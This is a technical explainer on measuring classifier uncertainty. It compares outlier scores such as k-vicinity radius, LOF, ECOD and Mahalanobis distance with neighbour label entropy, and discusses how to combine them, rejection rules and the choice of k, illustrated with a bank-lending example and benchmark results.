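Breunig and colleagues argue for a relative score with an example of 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, and two outliers. One outlier lies just outside the tight cluster. It stands out from that cluster, but it is closer to it than the members of the loose cluster are to one another. An older definition calls a point an outlier if nearly all the data lie beyond a fixed distance from it. They show that any setting of this definition that flags the outlier near the tight cluster also flags many members of the loose cluster.

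The *k*-vicinity radius has the same difficulty. Suppose that training examples lie on two long stretches of a line, far apart from each other. On the dense stretch they are 0.01 apart, and on the sparse one they are 1 apart. One query point lies 0.5 beyond the end of the dense stretch, and another lies midway between two examples in the middle of the sparse stretch. With *k* = 4, the two scores rank them in opposite orders:

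| Query point | *k*-vicinity radius | LOF |
|---|---|---|
| Just outside the dense stretch | 0.53 | 19.4 |
| Inside the sparse stretch | 1.5 | 1.00 |

At a bank, the dense region might contain salaried applicants, who are numerous and similar, and the sparse region self-employed applicants, who are fewer and more varied. If the bank sends applicants with a large radius to a human reviewer, the reviewer will mostly see self-employed people. If the bank uses LOF instead, the reviewer will see applicants who are unusual for their own group.

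But LOF can miss a lack of support that affects a whole group. If the bank lost nine out of ten of its records on self-employed applicants, evenly across the sparse stretch, the remaining examples would be 10 apart. A query point midway between two of them would have a radius of 15 instead of 1.5. The classifier would have only a tenth of the evidence there, but the point's LOF would still be 1.00 because its neighbours would be just as isolated. The radius therefore measures lack of support more directly, while LOF is better at finding inputs that don't fit in with the data around them.

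### ECOD and the distance to class means

Some outlier scores, such as ECOD (empirical cumulative distribution-based outlier detection), do not search for neighbours. ECOD examines one feature at a time. For each feature of the query point, it finds the shares of training examples with values at least as low and at least as high. It then adds up the negative logarithms of these shares across features, with one sum for the low tails and another for the high tails. A third sum uses only the tail towards which each feature is skewed. The final score is the largest of the three sums. For example, a salary higher than those of 99.9 per cent of past applicants adds 6.9 to the high-tail sum, while a median salary adds 0.7.

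ECOD requires neither a distance nor a value for *k*, and it is fast even with many features. But it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. An applicant aged 22 who has spent 20 years in the same job is impossible, though each value is common on its own. ECOD would give this record a low score, while its *k*-vicinity radius would probably be large.

Shahbazi and Asudeh replaced the radius in their combined scores with LOF and then with ECOD. On census records and on a data set of road altitudes, the relation between the combined scores and the model's errors barely changed. For the census records, they had used LOF to pick out outliers and moved these from the training data to the test set. Such clear outliers are probably easy to find with any of the three scores, so the test may understate how much the scores differ on borderline cases.

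The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a group, relative to the group's spread in that direction. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) gives the formula

D(*z*) = √[(*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)]

where *z* is the point's representation, μ the group's mean and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. A gap of 6 units counts as 3 in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, but as 60 where it is 0.1. For a classifier, the usual score is the distance to the nearest class mean, with one covariance matrix for all classes.

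In the example on the line, the class means are at 0.5 and 1.7, and the standard deviation within each class is 0.34. The distance is 0.6 for a, 1.8 for b and 12.6 for c. Point b scores three times as high as a because it lies between the two class means, although it has just as many training examples nearby. The formula fails for d because the vertical coordinate never varies in the training data, so Σ has no inverse. A common workaround, the pseudo-inverse, ignores that coordinate and gives d the same score as b.

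The method works best if each class forms one tight cluster. If a class consists of two separate groups, its mean may lie in the empty space between them, and a query point at that mean gets a distance of zero. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) contrasts this compact description of the training data with nearest-neighbour scores, which follow the shape of the data closely and make few assumptions about it. The compact description consists only of the class means and one matrix, so it avoids the neighbour search, which *ReMaD* (2026) notes can require a lot of computation for large data sets.

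### Neighbour distance inside a network

For images and text, researchers usually apply these scores to a network's internal activations. In 2022, Sun and others proposed scoring an input by its distance to the *k*-th nearest training example in the network's penultimate layer, just before the class scores. This distance is the *k*-vicinity radius in a learned representation. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Cosine and Euclidean distances rank neighbours in the same order if all vectors are first scaled to length 1.

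A network's own outputs can also provide outlier scores, and these take fewer resources to compute because they need no stored examples. One method uses the largest raw class score and treats a high value as a sign of certainty. *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* warns that this value often increases as an input moves away from the training data. By contrast, a neighbour distance measured on the input features must eventually grow. But if the distance is measured on a network's internal features, an unfamiliar input may be close to familiar ones, because classifiers tend to discard information that is irrelevant to their task. For example, a network trained to tell cows from camels may ignore the details that distinguish a screwdriver from both.

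### How neighbour distance performs in recent benchmarks

The standard test for such scores is out-of-distribution detection. A detector receives a mixture of familiar images, which belong to the classifier's classes, and foreign images, which do not, and must give the foreign ones higher outlier scores. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50 per cent and perfect separation gives 100. Researchers call foreign images "near" if they resemble the familiar classes and "far" if they are plainly different.

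*RankOOD* (2025) lists results for everyday photographs. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, tested 24 detectors on three kinds of medical images: tissue samples, surgical videos and brain scans. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built their test from mislabelled photographs in ImageNet's standard validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One of the 655 they found shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". They tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers, and the table includes an older one (ResNet50) and the most accurate (EVA02-L).

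| Test (AUROC, per cent) | Neighbour distance | Mahalanobis distance | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, far | 93.2 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Photographs, near | 81.6 | 61.9 | 83.3 |
| Medical images, near | 71.6 | 78.6 | 53.2 |
| Mislabelled ImageNet images, ResNet50 | 54.1 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Mislabelled ImageNet images, EVA02-L | 78.3 | 83.3 | 74.4 |

Neighbour distance does best where the foreign photographs are plainly different from the familiar classes, and falls slightly behind the network's own confidence where they resemble them. On the mislabelled ImageNet images, its result depends heavily on the classifier that supplies the representation, and with ResNet50 it is hardly better than guessing. Rozumnyi and colleagues also set each detector's threshold to accept 95 per cent of the familiar images, and measured how many foreign ones it accepted. Neighbour distance accepted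 between 75 and 92 per cent of the foreign images, depending on the classifier, and did worse than softmax confidence for seven of the eight classifiers.

Recent versions of the Mahalanobis distance do better. One variant first scales all representations to length 1. Another, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to the centre of all the training data, so that features unusual for every class count for less. For six of the eight classifiers, a detector with scaled representations let through the smallest share of foreign images of all 21 detectors. With one large network, DINOv3, the plain Mahalanobis distance let through 93 per cent of the foreign images, and combining both changes reduced this to 64 per cent, the lowest figure for any of these classifiers and detectors. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, observe that a familiar image is usually close to one class mean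 and far from all the others, so its distances vary widely, and they include this variance in the score. Their detector achieved the best results on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, under the rules of the widely used OpenOOD benchmark.

Distance-based scores also work well on medical images. In Gutbrod and colleagues' ranking of 24 detectors, the plain Mahalanobis distance came fourth and neighbour distance fifth. Scores based only on the network's outputs did much worse, although they tend to do better on everyday photographs. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may leave the familiar examples in tighter groups. *SABRE* (2026) likewise found that density-based scores on a network's features were the ones that still performed well when the type of data changed.

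Results varied widely within the medical average. For near foreign images, neighbour distance reached 98 per cent on the brain scans but only 55 per cent on the surgical videos. For far foreign images, the surgical classifier's result was 38 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The network had learned to recognise instruments in gall bladder operations, and it placed images of bowel polyps and eye surgery closer to its training examples than it placed many new images of gall bladder operations. It placed most instruments from robotic kidney surgery near the class "grasper", and its average confidence in that label was 94 per cent for these images, compared with 79 per cent for familiar ones. In such a representation, a small neighbour distance is not evidence that the training data contain similar cases.

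The top detector in the medical ranking has a different weakness. It combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers of the network, including early ones that respond to edges and colours, and its average on near foreign images was 96 per cent. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that this figure may be misleading. The detector separated tissue images almost perfectly when both the cell type and the scanner were new, but did far worse when only the cell type had changed. Much of its success seems to come from detecting a different scanner or stain, so it would be more useful for detecting that a hospital has replaced its equipment than for detecting an unfamiliar disease.

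These benchmarks also measure something slightly different from lack of support. The photograph of the Denison barb may resemble many training examples, since ImageNet contains plenty of fish. A low outlier score would then describe the training data correctly, but the prediction would still be wrong because Denison barb is not one of the 1,000 classes.

### Labels and local difficulty

None of these scores uses the labels of the query point's neighbours. Shahbazi and Asudeh note that whether a point is an outlier depends only on the density around it, not on how much the labels there vary. Shuffling the training labels would leave the *k*-vicinity radius, LOF and ECOD unchanged when they are computed from raw features. The Mahalanobis score would change, because it uses labels to group the training examples into classes, but it does not measure whether the labels around a query point agree.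 Labels also shape a network's representation during training, and so affect the distances measured in it, but the neighbour score is computed from those distances alone.

The scores also do not measure how difficult the task is near the query point. The number of examples that a prediction needs depends on how quickly the class changes from place to place, which cannot be determined from the positions of the training examples. Point a has a radius of 0.3 and a LOF of 1.03, so it appears well supported. This is reasonable if the class changes only once along the line. But if the true class alternated in strips 0.1 wide, the two examples closest to a, at 0.2 and 0.4, would both belong to the other class, and examples 0.2 apart would be far too sparse to learn the pattern. Point c has a LOF of 7.7, but the classifier can still predict it correctly if everything to the right of the boundary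 belongs to class B.

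## When do label entropy and outlier scores disagree, and how can they be combined?

Label entropy and the *k*-vicinity radius start from the same *k* training examples, but label entropy uses only their labels and the radius only their distances. The four query points from the earlier example, with twelve training examples on a line and *k* = 4, show all four combinations:

| | Neighbours agree | Neighbours split |
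|---|---|---|
| Training examples close by | a: radius 0.3, entropy 0 | b: radius 0.3, entropy 1 bit |
| Training examples far away | c: radius 4.4, entropy 0 | d: radius 5.01, entropy 1 bit |

Both scores mark a as safe and d as doubtful. They differ on b and c, and each score fails to flag one of them.

### What each score misses

Point c is the more serious failure, because label entropy is lowest where the prediction has almost no support. This is common far from the data, where a query point's nearest neighbours are the training examples on the edge of the data closest to it, and these often all belong to one class.

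In the example, a query point has mixed neighbours only if its horizontal position is between 0.8 and 1.4, however high above the line it lies. Suppose that query points are spread evenly around a circle centred on the class boundary at (1.1, 0). If the circle has a radius of 1, 19 per cent of them have mixed neighbours. At a radius of 5 it is 4 per cent, and at a radius of 50 only 0.4 per cent. Points c and d are almost equally far from the boundary, and their entropies differ only because c lies off the end of the line and d lies above its middle. (If the labels were noisy everywhere, distant points would have mixed neighbours too, but the entropy would still describe the edge of the data and not the query point.)

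Outlier scores do not flag b because they do not use the labels. Its *k*-vicinity radius is the same as a's and its local outlier factor is slightly lower, so by these measures b is at least as well supported as a.

The four query points in Shahbazi and Asudeh's example with the circular boundary cover three of the four cases. One resembles a, another resembles b, and the two distant points resemble c, because each has neighbours that all share one label, so its label entropy is zero. The classifier gets one of the distant points wrong. That point lies outside the circle but its neighbours all lie inside, so its correct label is the opposite of theirs.

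### strongRU and weakRU

Shahbazi and Asudeh combine P_o, the probability that the query point is an outlier, and P_u, the probability that it lies in an uncertain region, in two ways:

strongRU = P_o × P_u

weakRU = P_o + P_u − P_o × P_u

strongRU is meant as the probability that both problems are present, and weakRU as the probability that at least one is. With the default settings, and with the entropy in bits as P_u because there are two classes, the scores are:

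| Query point | P_o | P_u | strongRU | weakRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0.84 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
| d | 0.84 | 1 | 0.84 | 1 |

Ranking the entropy among the training examples instead, as the pseudocode does, lowers strongRU at d to 0.71 and weakRU at b to 0.84.

Shahbazi and Asudeh describe weakRU as a yellow flag, which a user can ignore when little is at stake, and strongRU as a red flag, which means the user should disregard the prediction or treat it with extra caution. But a prediction without a red flag can still be unreliable, because strongRU is zero at c, just as it is at a. An applicant unlike anyone the bank has lent to can have a strongRU of zero if the ten most similar borrowers all repaid. strongRU also stays low everywhere if the training data cover the input space evenly, as Shahbazi and Asudeh found with uniformly distributed data.

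weakRU does flag c, but the number alone doesn't reveal the reason. Knowing strongRU as well is not enough. The two scores add up to P_o + P_u, so one can work out the two probabilities from them, but not which is which. A query point with P_o = 0.84 and P_u = 0 has the same strongRU and weakRU as one with P_o = 0 and P_u = 0.84, although the remedies are different. A user therefore needs to see P_o and P_u themselves, and the mock-up of the banker's screen does include such a breakdown.

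### Are the two components independent?

Multiplying P_o by P_u gives the probability of both problems only if they are independent. Shahbazi and Asudeh argue that they are, because whether a point is an outlier depends on the density around it and not on its neighbours' labels. They concede that sparse areas might also tend to be uncertain, but compare choosing a query point to drawing a pair of coins from a bag. The coins in a pair may have similar biases, such as a 0.8 chance of heads for one and 0.75 for the other. But after the draw, the second coin has a 0.75 chance of heads however the first one lands.

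The answer works for coins because each toss is a separate chance event, but the radius and the entropy at a given query point are fixed numbers. The uncertainty is about where to draw the line between ordinary and outlying radii, and P_o is the probability that the query point's rank is above that line. The ranked version of P_u has the same meaning for entropy. Independence therefore requires errors in placing the two lines to be unrelated, which is doubtful if the same expert guessed both. When P_u is the entropy in bits, such as 0.88 for a 7:3 split, it isn't the probability of any event.

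How much this matters depends on the values. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, list three standard ways to extend "and" and "or" to numbers between 0 and 1, and the formulas for strongRU and weakRU are one of them. The other two give the results for the extreme forms of dependence:

| P_o = P_u = 0.5 | Both problems | At least one |
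|---|---|---|
| Independent: *ab* and *a* + *b* − *ab* | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Always together: min(*a*, *b*) and max(*a*, *b*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Together as rarely as possible: max(*a* + *b* − 1, 0) and min(*a* + *b*, 1) | 0 | 1 |

For points a to d, all three versions give the same scores, because P_u is either 0 or 1. The assumption matters most for query points with both moderate label entropy and a moderate outlier score.

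Shahbazi and Asudeh call the correlation between the two scores across query points "very minimal, if not zero" in their experiments, though they give no figure. But among the twelve training examples on the line, the correlation between radius and label entropy is −0.46, because the radii are largest at the two ends, where all the neighbours agree.

The correlation can also be positive. Suppose a sharp boundary between repayment and default runs through two groups of applicants, and neighbouring records are 0.01 apart in one group and 1 apart in the other. The ten nearest neighbours then reach a hundred times as far in the sparse group, so the strip with mixed neighbours along the boundary is a hundred times as wide. The shortage of records raises both the radius and the entropy. A warning from strongRU is justified there, but the score counts the same shortage twice.

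Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also often strongly correlated. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier comparison of 19 methods that found rank correlations of at least 0.78 on standard benchmarks. The researchers who ran that comparison attributed the correlations to the methods' failure to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues point out that the true quantities may be correlated too, for instance if a classifier makes most of its avoidable errors on ambiguous inputs.

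### The best rule is a weighted sum

Neither a product nor a probability of "at least one" is the best way to decide which predictions to withhold. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derived the best rule for a classifier that receives a mixture of familiar inputs and foreign ones, which come from some other source. The rule must accept at least a share *t* of the familiar inputs. Subject to that, it should minimise a weighted sum of the error rate on accepted familiar inputs, with weight 1 − α, and the share of foreign inputs that it accepts, with weight α. The solution is to withhold the prediction when

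*s*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) + [α*t*/(1 − α)] *g*(*x*)

exceeds a limit. Here *r*(*x*) is the probability that the classifier is wrong about a familiar input at *x*, and *g*(*x*) is the density of foreign inputs there divided by the density of familiar ones. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) had derived a similar rule.

Label entropy carries information about *r*, and an outlier score about *g*. The best rule is a sum, which is high if either term is high, so it can flag c, which strongRU cannot. weakRU is closer to the best rule because 1 − weakRU = (1 − P_o)(1 − P_u), so the logarithm of 1 − weakRU is the sum of one term for the outlier score and one for the entropy. But weakRU always gives the two terms equal weight. In the best rule, with *t* = 0.9, the factor in front of *g* is 0.9 if α is 0.5 and 0.1 if α is 0.1. A bank that loses little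 by scoring an unusual application could therefore give the outlier score less weight.

Estimating *g* is difficult because it depends on where foreign inputs come from, and the training data contain no information about that. Franc and colleagues prove that no method that learns from familiar data alone is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal rule for every pair of familiar and foreign distributions. The *k*-vicinity radius is a reasonable substitute for *g* if foreign inputs are spread evenly over the space, because *g* is then highest where the training data are sparsest, but it is a poor substitute if foreign inputs resemble familiar ones. Franc and colleagues suggest recording the inputs that a model receives in use, which need no labels, and training a second classifier to distinguish them from the training data. Its output can then be converted into an estimate of *g*.

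The weights also depend on the purpose of the decision. Like Kotelevskii and colleagues, Paplhám and colleagues separate the Bayes error from the error that a better classifier could avoid. The two should get equal weight if the aim is to keep errors of any kind low. If the aim is only to withhold predictions that a better classifier would improve, the avoidable error should get all the weight.

### Unified Uncertainty Calibration

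Many systems use a simpler rule, which *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* calls "reject or classify". It sets a limit on the outlier score, typically so that 95 per cent of familiar inputs fall below it. The system withholds a prediction for any input above the limit and classifies everything else, however ambiguous. The rule treats both decisions as completely certain, even when the score is close to the limit, and it rejects an input just above the limit even if its class is obvious.

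*Unified Uncertainty Calibration* replaces the limit with an extra class, "outside", which competes with the ordinary classes:

1. Compute the outlier score *u* for a fresh set of familiar inputs, and relabel the 5 per cent with the highest scores as "outside".
2. Fit a curve τ that converts *u* into a raw class score, so that the resulting probabilities match the labels, old and new, as closely as possible.
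3. For a query point, add τ(*u*) to the list of the classifier's raw class scores and apply the softmax to the whole list.

Suppose τ(*u*) is 1 for two inputs. The first has raw classifier scores of 2 and 0 for two classes, which give probabilities of 67 and 9 per cent for the classes and 24 per cent for "outside", so the system accepts it. The second has raw scores of 0 and 0, which give probabilities of 21, 21 and 58 per cent, so the system rejects it. The outlier score is the same in both cases, so the system accepts a mildly unusual input only if its class is clear.

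This exchange between the two kinds of uncertainty can also do harm. At a point like c, a neural network may assign a class with very high confidence, because raw scores often grow with distance from the data. If the raw scores are 8 and 0 and τ(*u*) is 6, the first class gets 88 per cent and the system accepts an input that the simple limit might have rejected. *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* calls this the "Dunning-Kruger" region, after the idea that people who know little about a subject tend to overrate their knowledge of it. An outlier score that grows faster than the raw scores would fix this, but τ is fitted only to familiar inputs, so it is also extrapolating at c.

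In tests on ImageNet with neighbour distance as the outlier score, the extra class reduced errors on most kinds of foreign images. For nature photographs that belonged to none of the classes, the error rate fell from 58.5 to 51.1 per cent, and for foreign images that looked more like the familiar classes it fell from 73.3 to 68.2 per cent. The system still accepted more than half of the images in both sets. The error rate rose slightly, from 81.4 to 82.1 per cent, for artistic renditions of familiar objects.

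The three probabilities also distinguish most of the four cases. *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* gives three examples: (0.9, 0.1, 0.0) for an input without uncertainty, like a; (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) for an ambiguous input, like b; and (0.1, 0.0, 0.9) for an unfamiliar input, like c. The vector for d would be something like (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), which is hardly different from the one for c.

Later methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty more clearly. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble, a group of classifiers trained for the same task. It compares aleatoric uncertainty to several doctors who all say they can't make a diagnosis, and epistemic uncertainty to several doctors who contradict one another. One adjustable constant makes each classifier's probabilities more or less extreme, and a second enlarges or reduces the differences between classifiers. Disagreement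 within an ensemble tends to grow away from the training data, so it can partly serve as an outlier score. On text classification, adjusting both constants improved the fit of the probabilities by up to 15 per cent over standard calibration methods.

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, set a separate limit for each score and accept a prediction only if it passes both. They measure success on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards accepting many correct predictions and few wrong or foreign ones. On CIFAR-100, adding neighbour distance to softmax confidence raised the result from 57.0 to 58.3 when the foreign images were plainly different, but only from 67.4 to 67.7 when they were similar. These figures are optimistic because Li and colleagues chose the limits on the test images, so a second limit could never lower the result, as it could always be set to let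 everything pass. In a smaller test with another outlier score and limits chosen on separate images, using both limits gave 26.0, compared with 24.4 and 24.9 for each alone. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) also reports the highest accuracy on recordings of brain activity from combining an outlier check with a confidence check.

### Ambiguity rejection and distance rejection

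The separation of b from c is much older than these methods. In 1970, Chow showed that a classifier that may decline to answer achieves the best trade-off between errors and refusals by answering only when its highest class probability exceeds 1 − *t*. A natural choice for *t* is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong decision. If a review costs a quarter as much as a mistake, the bank should accept a prediction when eight of the ten neighbours agree and review it when only seven do. With two classes, a limit of 0.8 bits on label entropy gives the same decisions.

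Chow's rule does not check whether an input is an outlier. In 1993, Dubuisson and Masson added a minimum for the density of the training data around the input. They called refusals for low density "distance rejection" and refusals of Chow's kind "ambiguity rejection". In Le Capitaine and Frélicot's description, the system returns an empty set for an outlier, because it fits none of the classes, and the set of all classes for an ambiguous input. Later rules can return some of the classes. For a handwritten digit whose neighbours are five 4s and five 9s, the answer would be "4 or 9", which is more useful to a reviewer than a refusal.

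Dubuisson and Masson's rule checks the density first, so it would reject both c and d for low density before using any labels. This makes more sense than scoring c as 0 and d as 0.84, as strongRU does, since their entropies differ only because the two points lie in different directions from the data. It seems best to use label entropy only after an outlier score has shown that the neighbours are close enough to be relevant.

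Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues observe in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) that a check run separately from the classifier usually detects only unfamiliar inputs, because it can only compare them with the training set. Label entropy is also computed separately, but it can detect ambiguity because it uses the training labels.

### What to do in each case

| Case | Check first | Then |
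|---|---|---|
| a: close, agree | Does the prediction match the neighbours' majority? | Accept it if so; if not, try another type of classifier |
| b: close, split | Are the neighbours' labels correct? | Add nearby examples; if the split remains, add a feature |
| c: far, agree | Is the input itself correct? | Collect labelled examples of this kind |
| d: far, split | Is the input itself correct? | Collect examples, then recompute the entropy |

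Even at point a, the prediction can be wrong if the classifier is the wrong type. A straight line cannot follow a circular boundary, so a linear classifier will misclassify some points whose neighbours are close and all share one label. Hendrickx and colleagues stress that more data does not fix this kind of error. A more flexible classifier may fix it, but it usually needs more examples and can fit chance patterns in them.

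At b, checking the labels comes first because it only requires looking at *k* records, while new examples and features have to be collected.

When the decision can't wait, a person has to make it. In case b, however, a banker who sees only the recorded details can do no better than the classifier, so a second look at the same record is of little use. The review is worthwhile if the banker can learn something new, for example by asking about other debts.

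At c, the first thing to check is whether the input contains a mistake, such as an annual salary entered as a monthly one. Hendrickx and colleagues also mention broken sensors, deliberate attempts to mislead the classifier, and changes in the population over time. If the input is correct, the remedy is to collect examples like it; relabelling the neighbours or adding a feature would not help. A human reviewer can help more here than at b, because an experienced banker may know about kinds of borrowers missing from the records. If many such inputs arrive at once, the population has probably changed and the classifier needs retraining.

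The same steps apply to point d, and its label entropy becomes informative only afterwards. If the bank collects four examples close to d, they replace the distant neighbours. If all four belong to class A, the entropy falls from 1 bit to zero and d becomes a case like a. If they split evenly, the entropy stays at 1 bit, but it now describes the area around d, and the steps for b apply.

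## How should k, the distance and the representation be chosen?

The same query point can look certain or uncertain depending on the number of neighbours and how one measures similarity. Suppose that a bank has lent to four fishermen, who all defaulted, and that the borrowers most similar to them all repaid. For a fifth fisherman, the label entropy with *k* = 4 is zero, and the predicted label is default. With *k* = 10, the neighbours are four defaulters and six repayers, and the entropy is 0.97 bits. With *k* = 50, the four fishermen are outnumbered by 46 repayers, so the entropy falls to 0.40 bits and the predicted label is repayment, even though every previous fisherman defaulted.

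A small *k* makes the score noisy and coarse. With two classes and *k* = 4, label entropy can only be 0, 0.81 or 1 bit.

### Choosing k by how well the neighbours predict

One way to choose *k* is to test how well the class proportions among the neighbours predict the labels of the training examples. Each example is left out in turn, and *p̂* is the share of its *k* nearest neighbours that belong to class 1. The best *k* gives the lowest Brier score, which is the average of (*y* − *p̂*)² over all examples, where *y* is 1 for class 1 and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means it rewards a forecaster most for giving the true probabilities. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) describes such rules as the gold standard for judging probability forecasts. Accuracy is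 a worse criterion here because a 6 : 4 vote and a 10 : 0 vote give the same prediction but very different entropies.

A large *k* works better when labels are noisy. If the probability of class 1 is *p* throughout the neighbourhood, the expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + 1/*k*). With 20 per cent of the labels flipped, the score falls from 0.24 for *k* = 2 to 0.176 for *k* = 10 and 0.163 for *k* = 50. Where the boundary between classes is sharp, a small *k* is better. For the twelve noise-free training examples on a line, the score rises from 0.042 for *k* = 2 to 0.052 for *k* = 4 and 0.079 for *k* = 6.

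A common rule of thumb is to set *k* to the square root of the number of examples. For a census data set with 32,560 records, this gives about 180, far more than the default of 10 that Shahbazi and Asudeh use.

### Tuning k together with the outlier share

Shahbazi and Asudeh also propose a way to tune *k* together with *c*, the share of training examples that count as outliers. They adapt it from a method for tuning the local outlier factor. For each combination of *k* and *c* on a grid:

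1. Compute the *k*-vicinity radius of all *n* training examples.
2. Call the *m* examples with the largest radii outliers, where *m* is *cn* rounded to a whole number, and call the next *m* inliers. The remaining examples play no part, since the aim is to separate the outliers from the examples most like them.
3. Take the logarithms of the radii, and compute the mean μ and variance σ² for each group.
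4. Compute the standardised difference T = (μ_out − μ_in) / √[(σ²_out + σ²_in)/*m*].

If *c* is known, the best *k* is the one with the largest T. Suppose each group has ten examples and the variance of the log radii is 0.04 in both. A *k* that gives typical radii of 0.5 for outliers and 0.2 for inliers has a T of 10.2. Another *k* that gives 0.55 and 0.30 has a T of only 6.8, so the first is better.

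If *c* is unknown, the largest T values for different shares can't be compared directly, because the groups differ in size. The method therefore converts each T into a quantile of a non-central t distribution with 2*m* − 2 degrees of freedom, which T would roughly follow if the log radii in each group were normally distributed. It then chooses the share with the highest quantile.

This procedure never uses the labels, so there is little reason to expect the chosen *k* to suit label entropy. It also finds a best *c* in data without outliers, since some examples always have larger radii than others. The radius and entropy components of strongRU and weakRU can use different values of *k*, and it seems better to tune the radius with T and the entropy with the Brier score. Shahbazi and Asudeh's experiments don't settle this, because they varied *k* (from 1 to 50) only to measure computing time.

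### Setting the threshold

Shahbazi and Asudeh use the labels to find the share of training examples in uncertain regions. They sort the label entropies from highest to lowest and look for the sharp drop, or "knee". Entropy rises steeply close to a decision boundary, so the examples before the knee should be near a boundary.

With two classes and *k* = 10, the entropy can take only six values. The largest gap between them is from 0.47 bits to zero, so the knee in the sorted curve may only separate examples with at least one dissenting neighbour from those with none. If a random 20 per cent of the labels are flipped, this drop comes after 89 per cent of the examples, and the rule would count all of those as uncertain. A share far above the usual 10 to 15 per cent is therefore a reason to check the curve before using the number.

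The limit can also be based on the number of cases that people can review. A bank that can review 5 per cent of its applicants would set the limit at the entropy that 5 per cent of the training examples exceed. But the entropy takes only a few values, so there may be no such limit. In the example with flipped labels, 2.6 per cent of the examples have an even split and 12 per cent have a split of 6 : 4 or closer, with no possible split in between. The bank could choose a larger *k*, or review the applicants with even splits first and then those with 6 : 4 splits and the largest radii.

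### A different k for each point

Since noise favours a large *k* and fine structure a small one, a single *k* is a compromise if the data contain both. *Evolutionary Adaptive Neighborhood Learning* therefore introduces EANK, a method that chooses *k* separately for each point:

*k*(*x*) = 1 + round[49 × s(*w*·*z*(*x*) + *b*)]

Here s is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so *k* lies between 1 and 50. The vector *z*(*x*) contains the label entropies among the 10 and 30 nearest neighbours and five other features of the point's surroundings: the distance to the tenth neighbour, that distance relative to the same distance for the point's neighbours, the distance to the first neighbour relative to the tenth, the vote margin, and whether the nearest neighbour agrees with the majority.

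A genetic algorithm finds the weights *w* and *b*. It starts with 40 candidate settings, some of which give every point the same *k*, and repeatedly combines and mutates the best. A candidate's fitness is its accuracy on left-out training examples, minus a penalty if nearby points get very different values of *k*.

The first test used artificial data with a clean checkerboard on the left and a straight boundary with flipped labels on the right:

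| Labels flipped on the right | Best single *k* | EANK's *k*, left / right | Accuracy, single *k* | Accuracy, EANK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.4 | 1.4 / 1.5 | 95.18% | 95.42% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 4.3 / 20.0 | 89.81% | 90.49% |
| 20% | 16.0 | 8.8 / 23.8 | 84.04% | 84.76% |
| 40% | 14.9 | 2.6 / 22.9 | 73.05% | 73.84% |

EANK found the right pattern, but it gained less than one percentage point even on data designed for it. On twelve public data sets, it had the best average rank of six nearest-neighbour methods and was significantly better than a fixed *k* of 5, but not significantly better than a single *k* tuned on the training data. It gained 1.52 points over the best single *k* on left-out training examples but only 0.01 on test data, so most of the apparent gain came from fitting chance patterns.

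These results concern the accuracy of a majority vote, not the quality of label entropy. Using EANK's *k* for label entropy would also make scores harder to compare, because the bias of the entropy estimate depends on *k*. A score of 0.7 bits from five neighbours would not indicate the same uncertainty as 0.7 bits from 40. For most data sets, a single *k* chosen with the Brier score seems a sensible start.

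### Rare classes

EANK maximises plain accuracy, which depends little on small classes. Label entropy has a related weakness, because its typical value depends on how common each class is. Suppose that 5 per cent of borrowers default and that the recorded features are useless, so a query point's neighbours are effectively a random sample of borrowers. With a large *k*, the average label entropy is about 0.29 bits, the entropy of a 95 : 5 split. With *k* = 10 it is 0.21 bits, and a limit of 0.8 bits would flag about 1 per cent of applicants, although the neighbours provide no information about any of them. If half of all borrowers defaulted and the features were still useless, the same limit would flag 89 per cent.

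A threshold chosen on one data set doesn't carry over to another with different class frequencies, because the entropy of a large random neighbourhood depends on those frequencies. In the credit card data that Shahbazi and Asudeh use, 22 per cent of customers defaulted, so such a neighbourhood would have an entropy of 0.76 bits.

One can correct for this by dividing each class's proportion *p*ᵢ among the neighbours by its share πᵢ of the training data, and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

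*q*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ (*p*ⱼ/πⱼ)

The corrected score is the entropy of the *q*ᵢ. For ten neighbours and a default rate of 5 per cent, the correction gives:

| Defaults among ten neighbours | Label entropy (bits) | Corrected share of defaults | Corrected entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 68% | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 83% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 89% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 95% | 0.29 |

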